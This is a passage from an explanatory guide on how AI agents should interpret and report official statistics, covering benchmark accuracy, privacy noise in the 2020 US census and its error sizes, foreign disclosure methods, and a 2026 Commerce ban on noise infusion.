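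OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the published answer on 69% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model with public weights, matched 53%. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5, but its score fell to 58% when Li and colleagues removed a tool for searching the documents by keyword. They conclude that the main difficulty was finding the right information, not reasoning about it. Nigenda and colleagues also found that poorly labeled variables and weak documentation made all their models perform worse.

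*LongDA* scored figures leniently, allowing an error of 5% or 1, whichever was larger, so if the published rate was 2%, anything from 1% to 3% passed. But more than half the questions asked for a list of figures, and every figure had to match. About 9% of GPT-5's answers were missing or in the wrong format, so not all its failures were statistical mistakes.

None of the questions in *LongDA* asked for a margin of error, so the test doesn't show whether agents can use replicate weights correctly. Every answer was already in an official publication, which makes *LongDA* a good test of calculation, but also means an agent with web access could have looked the answers up. The results are a good reason to search first, because even with code and all the necessary files, GPT-5 failed to reproduce nearly a third of the published answers.

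*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of statistical analysis, gave a similar result. With statistical tools, GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% on the part with fixed answers. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so current agents probably do better on all three tests.

### A correct calculation on the wrong data

An agent can write correct code and still give a wrong answer if the data don't measure what the user asked about. Suppose a user asks how much food assistance Americans received from the SNAP program in 2025. An agent could take the survey data behind the supplemental poverty measure, apply the weights correctly and still get less than half of the total in SNAP's own records. Better code or a larger sample wouldn't fix this if people leave benefits out of their survey answers.

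The margin of error can make this worse. It doesn't account for the gap, because every sample would have the same one. But the survey is large, so the margin around its total would be fairly small, and the user could take that as a sign that the figure is reliable.

A dataset can also be unsuitable because of the period it covers. Suppose a mill closed in 2023 in a town of 8,000 people, and a resident asks how much poverty rose the next year. The ACS has only five-year estimates for a town that small, and most of the 2020–2024 data come from before 2024. An agent could correctly subtract the 2015–2019 rate from the 2020–2024 rate and calculate the margin of error, but the result would be the change between two five-year periods, which is of little use for judging the effect of the closure.

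The agent should not give that number as the answer. It could say, "The survey can't show a one-year change in a town this small. The Census Bureau does estimate poverty for your whole county in single years, and I can compare 2023 with 2024." The agent should add that the county figure would still include many people with no connection to the mill.

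## How does privacy noise get into census figures, and how large is it?

The Census Bureau added random noise to most of its 2020 counts, then adjusted the results so they looked like ordinary counts again. These changes shift a county's published population by less than two people on average. They matter much more for census blocks, because the average error is about five people and a typical populated block has only 23 residents.

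### Why exact tables are risky

An agency that publishes enough exact tables about a small area can end up revealing individual answers. Imagine a block with three residents and three tables:

- Age and sex: a man in his forties, a woman in her forties and a woman in her seventies.
- Age and race: a White person and an Asian person in their forties, and a White person in their seventies.
- Sex and race: a White man, a White woman and an Asian woman.

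No table shows anyone's age, sex and race together. But the Asian resident is a woman and is in her forties, so the man in his forties and the woman in her seventies must both be White. Anyone can now write down all three records, which is called a reconstruction. If a company already has the name and age of the woman in her forties, it can add her race to its files. Attaching a name to a record is called re-identification.

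The Census Bureau simulated a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) concludes that an attacker could accurately reconstruct the records behind them. An earlier version of the claim was that an attacker with good outside data could re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

Critics dispute this. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) makes almost the opposite complaint, that for most blocks the "attack" only involves looking up a few published tables.

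Both may be partly right, because a table can show someone's age group without showing their exact age. But the lookup argument isn't evidence that the old tables were safe. If anyone can read a neighbor's race and age group straight from a table, an attacker can learn them without complex mathematics.

### Swapping households

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in different blocks. Suppose the only Asian family in a block has two adults and two children. The Bureau might swap its record with that of a White family a few streets away that also has two adults and two children. Both blocks would keep the right number of adults and children, but the figures would show no Asian residents in the first block and four too many in the second.

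The Bureau was more likely to swap households that stood out. It paired households with the same numbers of adults and children, so the 2010 block totals for all residents and for adults are exactly what it counted. The noise is in other characteristics, such as race.

The Bureau has never published the swapping rate or the detailed rules because an attacker could use them to undo the swaps. Without them, users can't calculate the likely error in a 2010 race count. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) describes a substitute for the swapping procedure, built from Bureau publications, court documents and interviews with staff. It finds that swapping and the 2020 method can produce errors of similar size but in different directions. A change in a block's racial makeup between 2010 and 2020 can therefore come partly from the change of method.

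### Differential privacy and the noise formula

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. Take the real census file and a copy that differs in one person's record, and run the same random procedure on both. For any set of possible results, the definition requires that

probability with the real file ≤ e^ε × probability with the copy + δ

ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. Apart from the tiny allowance δ, one person's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1.

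Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If a block is 95% White, a stranger can guess that a resident is White, and would probably guess the same if that resident had never answered the census. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (*The use of differential privacy for census data*, 2021) found that they could still predict people's race from names and addresses about as well with the noisy data. This is a reasonable worry about publishing detailed tables at all, but it doesn't show that differential privacy's guarantee failed.

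For 2020 the Bureau used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose budget is written ρ (rho). It compares the same two sets of probabilities using the Rényi divergence, which measures how different they are. The divergence has an adjustable setting, α, and a higher α puts more weight on the results that would reveal the most. The divergence must be no more than ρ × α for every α above 1. The practical advantage is that budgets add up, so ten questions with a budget of 0.01 each use 0.1 in total.

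The agency then adds noise from a bell-shaped distribution restricted to whole numbers. The formula for the amount of noise, which follows from a theorem in Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, is

variance = sensitivity² ÷ (2 × budget share)

Sensitivity measures how much the answers can change if one record changes. Suppose a query counts the adults and the children in a county. Changing one person's record from adult to child lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the squared sensitivity is 1² + 1² = 2. If the query gets a budget share of 0.01, the variance of the noise is 2 ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 100, and the standard deviation is 10. About two thirds of the noisy counts will then be within 10 of the true count, and about 95% within 20.

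Quadrupling the privacy budget halves the noise. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so noise of 10 barely matters for a county with 50,000 adults but makes the count for a block with 12 unusable.

### The 2020 algorithm, step by step

The Bureau's system for 2020 is called TopDown because it starts with the whole country and ends with blocks. In between are states, counties, tracts (typically about 4,000 people) and block groups (about 1,200). For the first detailed release, the data that states use to draw voting districts, it worked as follows:

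1. The Bureau divided the budget among the six levels, and then among the questions at each level.
2. The software counted the answers in the confidential file and added noise to each count. The questions ranged from the total population to the number of people in each of 2,016 combinations of housing type, age group, Hispanic origin and race.
3. For the nation, it found the set of numbers that came closest to the noisy measurements without going below zero, and rounded them to whole numbers. More precise measurements counted for more.
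4. It did the same for the states, with the extra condition that they add up to the national figures, then for the counties in each state, and so on down to the blocks.
5. It wrote an artificial record for each person, and the Bureau's usual software made the tables from those records.

For example, suppose the adjustment software has already set an area's population at 60. The area has three blocks, whose real populations are 50, 10 and 0 and whose noisy measurements are 54, 2 and −5. A block can't have −5 residents, so the software changes the −5 to 0. The other two measurements add up to 56, so it adds 2 to each to reach 60. The published populations are then 56, 4 and 0, which look like ordinary counts and add up to 60, but the first two are wrong.

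Some figures skip the noise entirely. These invariants are:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons and dormitories

The Census Bureau adds no noise to state population totals, which determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The national total of about 331 million therefore also matches the Bureau's own count exactly. The Bureau does add noise to county and city totals and to the number of people in a prison, but not to the number of prisons in a block.

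The total privacy budget for this release was ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for tables about people and 0.07 for tables about housing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) gives the same budget as ε = 19.61, including 17.14 for tables about people.

Taken alone, an ε of 17.14 is a very weak guarantee, because it allows one person's record to make a result about 28 million times as likely. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single value of ε gives a very incomplete picture of the protection. This value describes the worst case for all the tables about people together. Only 4% of that privacy budget went to the block level, and that share mainly determines how well the data hide where someone lives. The guarantee does not cover the state totals and other invariants.

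The Bureau looked for the smallest budget that met its accuracy targets, and those targets required one this large. The main target concerned the largest racial or ethnic group in an area of at least 500 people. The group's published share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its counted share at least 95% of the time. In tests on 2010 data, the final settings met this target even for towns of 200 to 249 people.

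The Bureau later ran a larger set of 2020 tables, which include details such as single years of age, through the system. The software handled people and housing units separately, so the tables on people can contradict the tables on housing. The Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census DHC* describes these inconsistencies as an intentional part of the protection. An agent that divides a block's population by its number of occupied homes to get the average household size could get an absurd answer, even if it copied both figures correctly.

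### Why small counts come out too high

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the adjustment that changes negative counts to 0 introduces bias. If the real count is 0 and the noise is equally likely to be +5 or −5, the noisy count averages 0. Changing the −5 to 0 raises that average to 2.5. Because the total for the larger area stays fixed, the extra people must be subtracted from other blocks, mostly those with large populations.

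Abowd and colleagues measured this by running the final system on 2010 census data. The average error below is calculated without regard to direction, while the median shows whether the errors tend to be positive or negative.

| People counted in the block | Number of blocks | Average error | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 191,175 | 2.7 | +2 |
| 1 to 9 | 1,823,665 | 3.3 | +1 |
| 10 to 99 | 3,666,266 | 4.8 | 0 |
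| 100 to 999 | 707,291 | 9.2 | −5 |
| 1,000 or more | 9,805 | 27.1 | −26 |

The first row means that the system put more than half a million people in blocks where the census had counted nobody. A typical block with over 1,000 residents lost 26.

Part of the privacy error is systematic, so running the system again wouldn't remove it. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, compared two independent runs on the 2010 data. For the voting-age population of towns and cities, the errors in the two runs had a correlation of 0.63. They square this number and conclude that about 40% of the variance is systematic. That probably understates the systematic share. If the error in each run is a fixed part plus independent noise, the fixed part's share of the variance equals the correlation itself, or 63%.

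### Why the kind of area matters

Suppose an agency measures ten blocks separately, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. The variance of the total noise in their sum is 10 × 100 = 1,000, so its standard deviation is about 32. If the agency had instead measured the whole area once with the same precision, the standard deviation would have been 10.

The Bureau measures at every level mainly because noise accumulates when block counts are added together. Abowd and colleagues give an extreme example with 5,892,698 blocks. If the Bureau spent its whole privacy budget on blocks and measured each with a standard deviation of 1, the national total would have a standard deviation of about 2,400. Dividing the same budget equally among six levels would give every measurement a standard deviation of about 2.4. Counts for single blocks would become less accurate, but the count for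 any area of more than six blocks would become more accurate if the Bureau measured that area directly.

The Bureau actually divided the budget very unequally. The noise column in this table is calculated from the published budget shares using the formula above. The errors again come from the 2010 test.

| Level | Share of the budget for people | Noise in the measured total (standard deviation) | Average error in the final total |
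| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 35.1% | exact | 0 |
| County | 10.9% | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 2.5 | 1.94 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.8 | 16.0 |
| Block | 4.0% | 89 | 4.85 |

The other 2.5% went to the national level. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 produces an average error of about 1.7, so the adjustment hardly changes the county counts. It changes block counts greatly. Noise with a standard deviation of 89 would make the count for a block of 23 people useless, but the software also uses the rough population of the surrounding area and the fact that no block can have fewer than zero people.

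Block groups have the least noise but the largest error because the Bureau measured different block groups from the ones in its tables. It drew these itself, with boundaries that fit towns and tribal areas better, and allocated the 30.6% of the privacy-loss budget to them. The official block groups cut across them, so the error in an official block group includes the errors of many smaller pieces.

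The same thing happens with voting districts, school districts and neighborhoods. An agent can't judge the error from an area's population alone. A tract and a neighborhood may both have 4,000 residents, but the Bureau measured only the tract. Adding up the blocks in a complete tract gives a total with the tract's small error, but the error is larger for the same number of blocks scattered across a city.

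States get 35% of the privacy budget even though their total populations are exact. Most of that share is used to separate the population of tribal areas from the rest of each state. By the formula, the measured total for all the tribal areas in Arizona has a standard deviation of only about one person. The figure for a single reservation, such as the 9,561 for the Tohono O'odham, can be off by more.

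In small areas, counts of racial groups are less reliable than counts of the total population. Kenny and colleagues estimate a typical error of about three people for a racial group in a block, which can exceed the size of the group. They found that swapping had produced errors of about the same size in 2010, so that year's counts of racial groups are no more reliable, although its block population totals were exact.

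### Did the noise undercount diverse areas?

In April 2021 the Census Bureau published an early test version of the 2010 census with privacy noise added at ε = 12.2. Kenny and colleagues compared it with the original 2010 figures for voting precincts and found that racially mixed precincts tended to lose people while more uniform ones gained them. The average change in a precinct's population was around 1%. They warned that districts with equal populations on paper could be noticeably unequal in reality. However, the characteristics they studied explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the errors, so most of it was random.

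The paper quickly became part of a lawsuit in which Alabama challenged the new method. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan's Supplemental Report* (2021) included an attached reply from Sam Wang and Ari Goldbloom-Helzner of Princeton University. They simulated 10,000 plans for Alabama's House districts and found that the new noise changed a plan's largest population difference by only a fraction of a percentage point.

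Wang and Goldbloom-Helzner also objected that the 2010 figures weren't the true counts, because swapping had already altered them. This is a good objection to the paper's results about race, but not to the finding that mixed precincts lost people, because swapping had left total populations unchanged.

Six days after that court filing, the Bureau announced its final settings. It had raised ε to 19.61 and changed the adjustment, partly because users had complained about counts in diverse areas. The bias is now much smaller but remains. In the Bureau's own test, the most diverse fifth of block groups lost 2.9 people on average, and the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. The 2023 study by Kenny and colleagues also found average undercounts of one to three people in mixed block groups and voting districts. For a block group of 1,200 people, a loss of 2.9 is about 0.2%.

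The argument continued after the release, when Bureau officials accused the researchers of using percentage changes that exaggerate the errors. In a 2024 letter, *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues denied ever using them and pointed out that the Bureau had acknowledged and addressed the undercount they reported. The two sides' published numbers still agree closely on the size of the remaining errors.

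### How does privacy noise compare with other errors?

The Bureau has simulated the other errors in the 2010 census, such as missed people and wrong addresses, and Abowd and colleagues set them beside the privacy errors:

| Average error in total population | Block | County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy noise, after adjustment | 4.8 | 1.75 |
| Errors in carrying out the census | 1.5 | 117 |
| Missed people and wrongly counted people | 5.4 | 964 |

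Privacy noise is negligible for counties. For blocks, it is about as large as the error from missed and wrongly counted people. Kenny and colleagues calculate that it raises the overall variance by about 75%, which makes the typical error roughly a third larger. In the smallest blocks, those with one to nine people, the average error from privacy noise is 3.3, compared with 0.4 from missed and wrongly counted people.

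Random noise mostly cancels out when someone adds up counts for many areas, but an undercount of the same group everywhere doesn't. Wang and Goldbloom-Helzner note that the 2010 census missed 2.1% of Black residents and 1.5% of Hispanic residents. The Bureau's Post-Enumeration Survey, which checks the census against a separate sample of households, estimated 2020 undercounts of about 3.3% and 5.0% for the same groups. If the 2020 rate for Hispanic residents held in a tract with 1,000 of them, the census would have missed about 50, compared with an average privacy error of about four in a tract's Hispanic count.

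Sampling error is often larger than privacy error. The American Community Survey's estimate for the Tohono O'odham population has a margin of error of 892 people. The privacy error in the census count is unknown, but for an area of that size it is almost certainly far smaller.

*Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (Steed, Liu and colleagues, 2022) simulated how errors in poverty estimates change federal grants to school districts. Adding privacy noise sent some money to the wrong districts, but far less than the errors already in the estimates did. The noise was hypothetical, so the study is evidence about the relative size of the two effects, not about how much money any district lost because of privacy noise in the 2020 census.

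Because of undercounts, most county and city figures would be about as uncertain without privacy noise as they are with it. The noise can still do harm, since a block count contains both errors. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise infusion in its statistical products, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, but the 2020 counts already contain it.

### What other countries do

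Several other census offices also make random changes, usually with simpler methods than TopDown. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics swapped some households between areas, then slightly changed some of the counts in its tables using a "cell key" method. This method gives every record a random number and combines the numbers of the people in a cell to decide how much to change the count. The same group of people therefore gets the same change every time, so nobody can remove the noise by requesting a table repeatedly and averaging the results.

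The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses a similar method. It changes totals separately from the counts inside a table, so the rows may not add up to the published total. If an agent replaces the published total with the sum of the rows to make the table consistent, the new total will usually be less accurate, because it contains the noise from every row.

Statistics Canada randomly rounds most census counts to a multiple of 5. A count of 12 becomes 10 three times out of five and 15 otherwise, which gives 12 on average. Unlike TopDown's adjustment, this doesn't raise small counts on average. A count of 1 becomes 0 four times out of five and 5 otherwise, so a published 0 doesn't always mean that nobody was there.

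## How should an agent report a figure that contains privacy noise?

Most published tables from the 2020 US census contain privacy noise but give no margin of error for it, so an agent has to learn about the noise from the Census Bureau's documentation. The agent should mention the noise only if it could change what the user concludes. A state's total population needs no privacy caveat, and a large city's rarely does. For the count of a small group in a small town, the agent should usually give a range, and it should always include a warning with a figure for a single block.

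### Which products come with error ranges?

An agent can request the margin of error along with an American Community Survey (ACS) estimate, but the main 2020 census tables don't include margins of error. One reason is that there is no simple formula for calculating them, as Ashmead, Hawes and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty*. The Census Bureau adjusted the noisy counts before publishing them, and the effect of those adjustments depends on the data.

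The Census Bureau's *What to Expect* (2023) states the goal of a 90% range for every figure in the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC), the larger set of 2020 tables. The Bureau instead released files from which people can calculate ranges themselves. Its *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) describes these files as a resource for "experienced users".

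Two more specialized products do come with ranges or margins:

| Product | Contents | Guidance on noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redistricting data and DHC | Population, age, race and housing, down to the block | Average errors, in separate files |
| Detailed DHC-A | About 1,500 ethnic groups and tribes | 95% margin of ±3 for the nation and states, ±11 for smaller areas |
| Supplemental DHC | People and households combined, for the nation and states only | A 90% range beside each figure |

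The Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023) gives the margins of error for the Detailed DHC-A at a 95% confidence level. The ACS uses 90%, so an agent comparing the two should convert one margin to the other's confidence level. For example, a margin of 11 at 95% is about 9 at 90%.

The ±11 margin applies to a single count, but some totals are sums of several counts. If a group has 1,000 to 4,999 members in a town, the Bureau publishes eight counts by sex and age and adds them up to get the total. With independent noise in each count, the total's margin is 11 × √8, or about ±31.

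The ranges in the Supplemental DHC cover only part of the error. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the Supplemental Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2024), they don't account for people the census missed or for another privacy step, in which the Bureau removed people at random from very large households.

### What should the agent say?

The figures for the town and the block in these sample answers are invented.

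| Figure | Sample answer |
| --- | --- |
| A state's population | "The 2020 census counted 7,151,502 people in Arizona." |
| A large city's population | "The City and County of Honolulu had 1,016,508 residents in the 2020 census." |
| A small group in a small town | "The 2020 census figure is 64 Vietnamese residents. The Census Bureau made a small random change to this number to protect privacy, and the number it counted was probably between 53 and 75." |
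| A single block | "The published figure is 23 people, but it could easily be off by five or more because of random changes that protect privacy. The surrounding census tract has 4,120 residents, and that figure is much more accurate." |

The word "counted" is right for Arizona, because the Bureau publishes state totals without noise, but it would be slightly wrong for the other three. Only the total is exempt from noise, so the figure of 77,652 Hispanic residents in Washington, DC, contains some, though almost certainly too little to mention.

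Honolulu's total contains noise too, but the average error for a county is less than two people. If a user says they need the exact number, one sentence about the noise is enough.

When a user asks about a block, the agent offers the figure for its tract rather than its block group, because the average error is about 2 people for a tract and 16 for a block group. If the tract is too large to be useful, the agent can add up several neighboring blocks, as the Census Bureau recommends, which makes the error smaller relative to the total.

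For the Detailed DHC-A, the advice is instead to combine as few figures as possible. Suppose a user wants the Mexican population of the ten Arizona counties that are mostly urban. The Census Bureau suggests subtracting the other five counties' figures from the state total, which takes six noisy figures instead of ten.

If an agent finds figures that contradict each other, such as more homeowners of one race than people of that race, it should mention the noise as a likely reason. It shouldn't change either figure to make them agree.

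Privacy noise tends to change a percentage more when the group it describes is small. The Census Bureau's *Assessing Disclosure Avoidance Uncertainty in the 2020 Census* lists how large a group must be for a percentage to change by less than five points in at least 90% of areas. For the share of households that are married couples, the minimum is about 75 to 99 households in a tract and about 225 to 249 in a town. For the share of Native American households that own their home without a mortgage, the minimum is nearly 600 Native American households in a town, and few towns have that many.

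A percentage can pass this test even when the count behind it is badly wrong. In one of the factsheet's made-up examples, noise changes a tract's figures from 1 female married couple among 1,000 households to 2 among 1,003. This doubles the number of couples but changes their share by only 0.1 percentage points. An agent could safely report that such couples make up well under 1% of households, but not that there are two.

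### Comparing 2020 with 2010

Swapping left each area's 2010 population exactly as counted, so a change in total population from 2010 to 2020 contains noise only from 2020. For a city of 2,500 people, that noise is between −5 and +6 in 90% of cases, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022). If such a city's published population rose from 2,440 in 2010 to 2,500 in 2020, the increase before noise was added was probably between 54 and 65. An agent can simply say that the population rose by about 60.

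The change in a racial group's published count between two years contains privacy errors from both years. Suppose a block's published number of Asian residents rose from 4 to 9. The typical error for a racial group in a block is about three people in each year, so the typical error in the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the 90% margin is about 7, which is more than the increase of 5. A fair answer is, "The published number rose from 4 to 9, but changes made to protect privacy could explain the whole increase."

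Kenny and colleagues found that swapping tended to overstate the number of White residents in the largest cities and understate the numbers of Hispanic, Black and Asian residents. The 2020 method has a smaller bias there, so a small part of the apparent growth in a big city's diversity could come from the change of method.

For detailed ethnic groups, a change in definitions can matter more than the noise. In 2010 the Bureau counted people who wrote "Sikh" as Asian Indian, but in 2020 it counted them separately. An agent that compares the two Asian Indian figures should mention this change before the noise.

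### How can an agent calculate a range?

One method uses the noisy measurement files, which contain the Bureau's counts after it added noise but before it adjusted them. Each count comes with the variance of its noise. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (McCartan, Simko and Imai, 2023) shows how to turn these counts into an estimate. In its example, adding an area's counts of 204 Hispanic children and 1,812 Hispanic adults gives an estimate of 2,016 Hispanic residents. If each count has a variance of 100 (an invented figure), the total has a variance of 200, and its 90% margin of error is 1.645 × √200, or about 23.

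The files usually contain several measurements of the same thing. Suppose another gives 2,030 Hispanic residents with a variance of 50. The agent can average the two, giving the more precise measurement four times the weight. The result is about 2,027, with a margin of about 10.

The measurements are equally likely to be too high or too low, which is an advantage of this method, but they are very noisy for small areas. Kenny and colleagues found an average error of 39 people for a block, compared with about 5 in the published figures. The range applies to the new estimate, not the published figure, which can fall outside it. If the Bureau published 2,045 for this area, an agent that gave "2,045, with a range of 2,017 to 2,037" would confuse people.

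The files are also hard to use. McCartan and colleagues had to copy the codes' meanings from the Bureau's software, and most of the areas don't match those in ordinary tables. To estimate the population of a school district, they recommend adding up the whole tracts inside it, then the Bureau's special block groups in what remains, and finally any single blocks still left. Adding up all the blocks would be simpler but much noisier.

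A more complete method would use every measurement in the files at once. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2023) mentions that the Bureau was considering an experimental release of ranges calculated this way.

The other main method is simulation. The Bureau could measure the effect of the noise by running its system many times on the confidential answers, but every run would weaken people's privacy. Ashmead and colleagues instead ran the system on its own published output. The differences between that output and the new results show roughly how large the original errors were.

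They tested this on 2010 data, for which they could also run the system 100 times on the confidential answers. The two sets of errors generally matched, and 25 simulations worked nearly as well as 100. The Bureau has since released 50 simulations of the 2020 census, described in the Census Bureau's *Estimating Confidence Intervals for 2020 Census Statistics Using Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation*. To use them, an agent:

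1. calculates the figure it wants from each of the 50 simulations
2. subtracts the published figure from each result and squares the difference
3. averages the squares and takes the square root
4. multiplies by 2.015 to get the 90% margin
5. rounds the ends of the range outward to whole numbers, with zero as the minimum

Suppose a town has a published total of 40 Black residents, and step 3 gives 3. The margin is about 6, and the range after rounding is 33 to 47. (For some larger counts, Ashmead and colleagues also recommend correcting for a tendency of the simulations to come out too high or too low.)

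Simulation works less well when the adjustments push a figure strongly in one direction. For the number of US households with nobody over 65, the simulations were about 41,000 too low on average, and the range was more than 165,000 households wide. Ashmead and colleagues suggest using the noisy measurements for such figures. In small areas, the simulations can underestimate the bias that the adjustments cause. They also contain only the major racial groups, so they can't give a range for a town's Vietnamese residents.

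An agent shouldn't run new simulations, because each one costs about $1,500 for the redistricting data and $10,000 for the DHC. The Bureau's 50 simulations are free, but they contain more than 16 billion records of people, far too many to process for a quick question. It would be better if someone calculated the ranges in advance and offered them through an API. Cantabular's website *Build 2020 census cross-tabulations with confidence intervals* already calculates 90% ranges for custom tables, though the public version covers only four states.

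Researchers may also be able to make the figures themselves more accurate. *Denoising the US Census* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a new way to adjust the noisy measurements. It uses data from a county's tracts to improve the figure for the county, which the Bureau's system doesn't do. In tests with simulated noise, the method reduced the error in county counts of racial groups by 21% to 36%.

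Anyone could apply this method to the real 2020 measurements. A county would then have both an official figure and a research estimate that is probably more accurate. When someone asks for the census population, an agent should still give the official figure, and label the research estimate as one that the Bureau didn't publish.

### How do people handle noisy data?

In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) studied how 15 people with data-analysis experience worked with two sets of Wikipedia page views. In one, Wikipedia's parent organization had rounded each daily number up to the next 100. In the other, it had used differential privacy, which gave each number a 95% margin of error of about 36 views. Only three participants already had any real familiarity with differential privacy.

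The participants read a short guide to each dataset and then did three tasks:

- Find the most-viewed page on a given day and give a 95% range for its real number of views.
- Give the page's average daily views over ten days, again with a range.
- Explain how to work out the chance that two pages with the same published number really had the same number of views.

Fourteen of the 15 participants got the first range right, because they could take the margin from the guide. The second task, which used the average of ten days of data, was much harder. With differential privacy, the errors partly cancel out, so the margin of the average is 36 ÷ √10, or about 11. With rounding, the range stays the same, because every day's number could be up to 99 too high. Many participants thought that using ten days of data would make the average less certain, and one compared the growing error to interest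 on a savings account. Only three people got both the differential privacy and rounding answers right.

This suggests that an agent should calculate the range for the specific figure it reports. A general note such as "each number has a margin of 36" leaves users to do a calculation that even experienced analysts get wrong.

Participants also thought that a round number makes people expect some imprecision, while an exact-looking one needs an explanation. In casual answers, an agent can therefore write "about 60 Vietnamese residents" instead of "64". It should also give the exact published figure if the user might want to quote it.

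Several participants assumed that the more accurate dataset must protect privacy less, which doesn't follow. An agent that describes the noise as very small might therefore need to add that the noise still protects people's privacy.

This was a small interview study of analysts, and it didn't compare different wordings, so these suggestions are only reasonable guesses. No study seems to have tested how language models handle privacy noise in census data, at least among research preprints since January 2025.

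### False precision and false doubt

An agent can treat a noisy figure as more exact than it is. It might report that a block has "exactly four Asian residents", or rank a city's blocks by their share of children and name the one with the highest share. The blocks at the top and bottom of such a ranking are especially likely to be there because of noise, since small blocks have the most extreme percentages.

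For most places, the random noise that the government added to the 2020 census is tiny compared with the errors from missed people, and earlier censuses contained random changes too. An agent therefore also shouldn't call the 2020 census unreliable because of the noise. The Department of Commerce's 2026 ban on noise is a policy decision and doesn't show that the 2020 totals are wrong, though users could take it that way.

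Unwarranted doubt can also lead people to blame privacy noise for errors it didn't cause. Suppose the mayor of a city of 2,500 thinks the census missed 200 residents and asks whether privacy noise is responsible. The agent should say, "Almost certainly not, because the noise in a city this size is usually no more than about six people. I'd check for missed homes or a wrong boundary."

Some doubts are justified, though. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an independent review, supported the aim of the new privacy system but found that it delayed the results, reduced the amount of data and lowered the quality of some of it.

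Even a justified warning about privacy noise can be too broad. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2023), a workshop report, includes a warning that 503 of a region's 1,416 small planning zones have unreliable census data because they have fewer than 450 people. But the Census Bureau chose that threshold by testing the racial makeup of block groups. A zone of 400 people can have an unreliable racial breakdown but a population total accurate enough for planning a school.

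### Should ordinary users hear about the noise?

Most people who ask for a city's population don't need an explanation of privacy noise. If every census answer included one, many users would ignore it like any other disclaimer, and some would conclude from it that the whole census is unreliable.

An agent probably doesn't need to mention privacy noise every time it reports a figure. The same figure also contains much larger errors from missed people, and almost nobody expects an agent to list those every time. It is still reasonable to worry that an agent could seem to be hiding something if it leaves the noise out, since users can't see the noise and a published figure of 1,016,508 looks like an exact count. A link to the Bureau's explanation would satisfy curious users without distracting the rest.

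An agent can decide whether to mention the noise by checking whether a typical amount of it would change the answer to the user's question. It doesn't need to warn someone who asks whether Honolulu has more than a million people, but it should warn someone who asks whether any children live on a particular block, because the noise could change that answer from yes to no.

When the agent does mention noise, it should say something like "small random changes to protect privacy" instead of "noise," a word most people don't use in this sense. The longer phrase also gives the reason for the changes.

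The test also depends on which number the user is asking about. For example, federal transit funding rules treat areas above and below 200,000 residents differently, based on census figures. If an area's published population is 200,003, the noise could have pushed it over the threshold. But an official who asks which rules apply to the area needs only the published figure, because that is the number the rules use.

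## What should an agent do with rounded, withheld or delayed figures?

An agent should report a rounded figure as rounded, and give the range of values it could represent if that range could change the user's conclusion. It should never treat a withheld figure as zero or guess its value, but it can offer a figure for a broader category instead. If a release is late, the agent should give the newest figure available and the agency's reason for the delay. Rounded and withheld figures will probably become more common in US data, because the Department of Commerce has banned the main alternative, adding random noise.

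### The order of June 4, 2026

The ban is in Department Administrative Order 216-26, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It took effect on June 4 and covers nearly all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, release to the public. The order defines three kinds of privacy protection and ranks them:

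1. Coarsening means publishing less detail, through rounding, grouping or ranges. The agencies should prefer it for every product.
2. Suppression means withholding a value. It is a last resort, for cases where the law rules out coarsening or where coarsening would make a product largely inaccurate or useless.
3. Noise infusion means adding random values to the data. The agencies may no longer use it.

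The Bureau of Labor Statistics belongs to a different department, so the order doesn't directly apply to its figures, though the Census Bureau conducts some surveys for it.

The ban includes record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), according to the Census Bureau's August 2026 post *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. The ban applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census and 2024 American Community Survey (ACS) stay as they are. An agent therefore still has to allow for the noise in 2020 counts.

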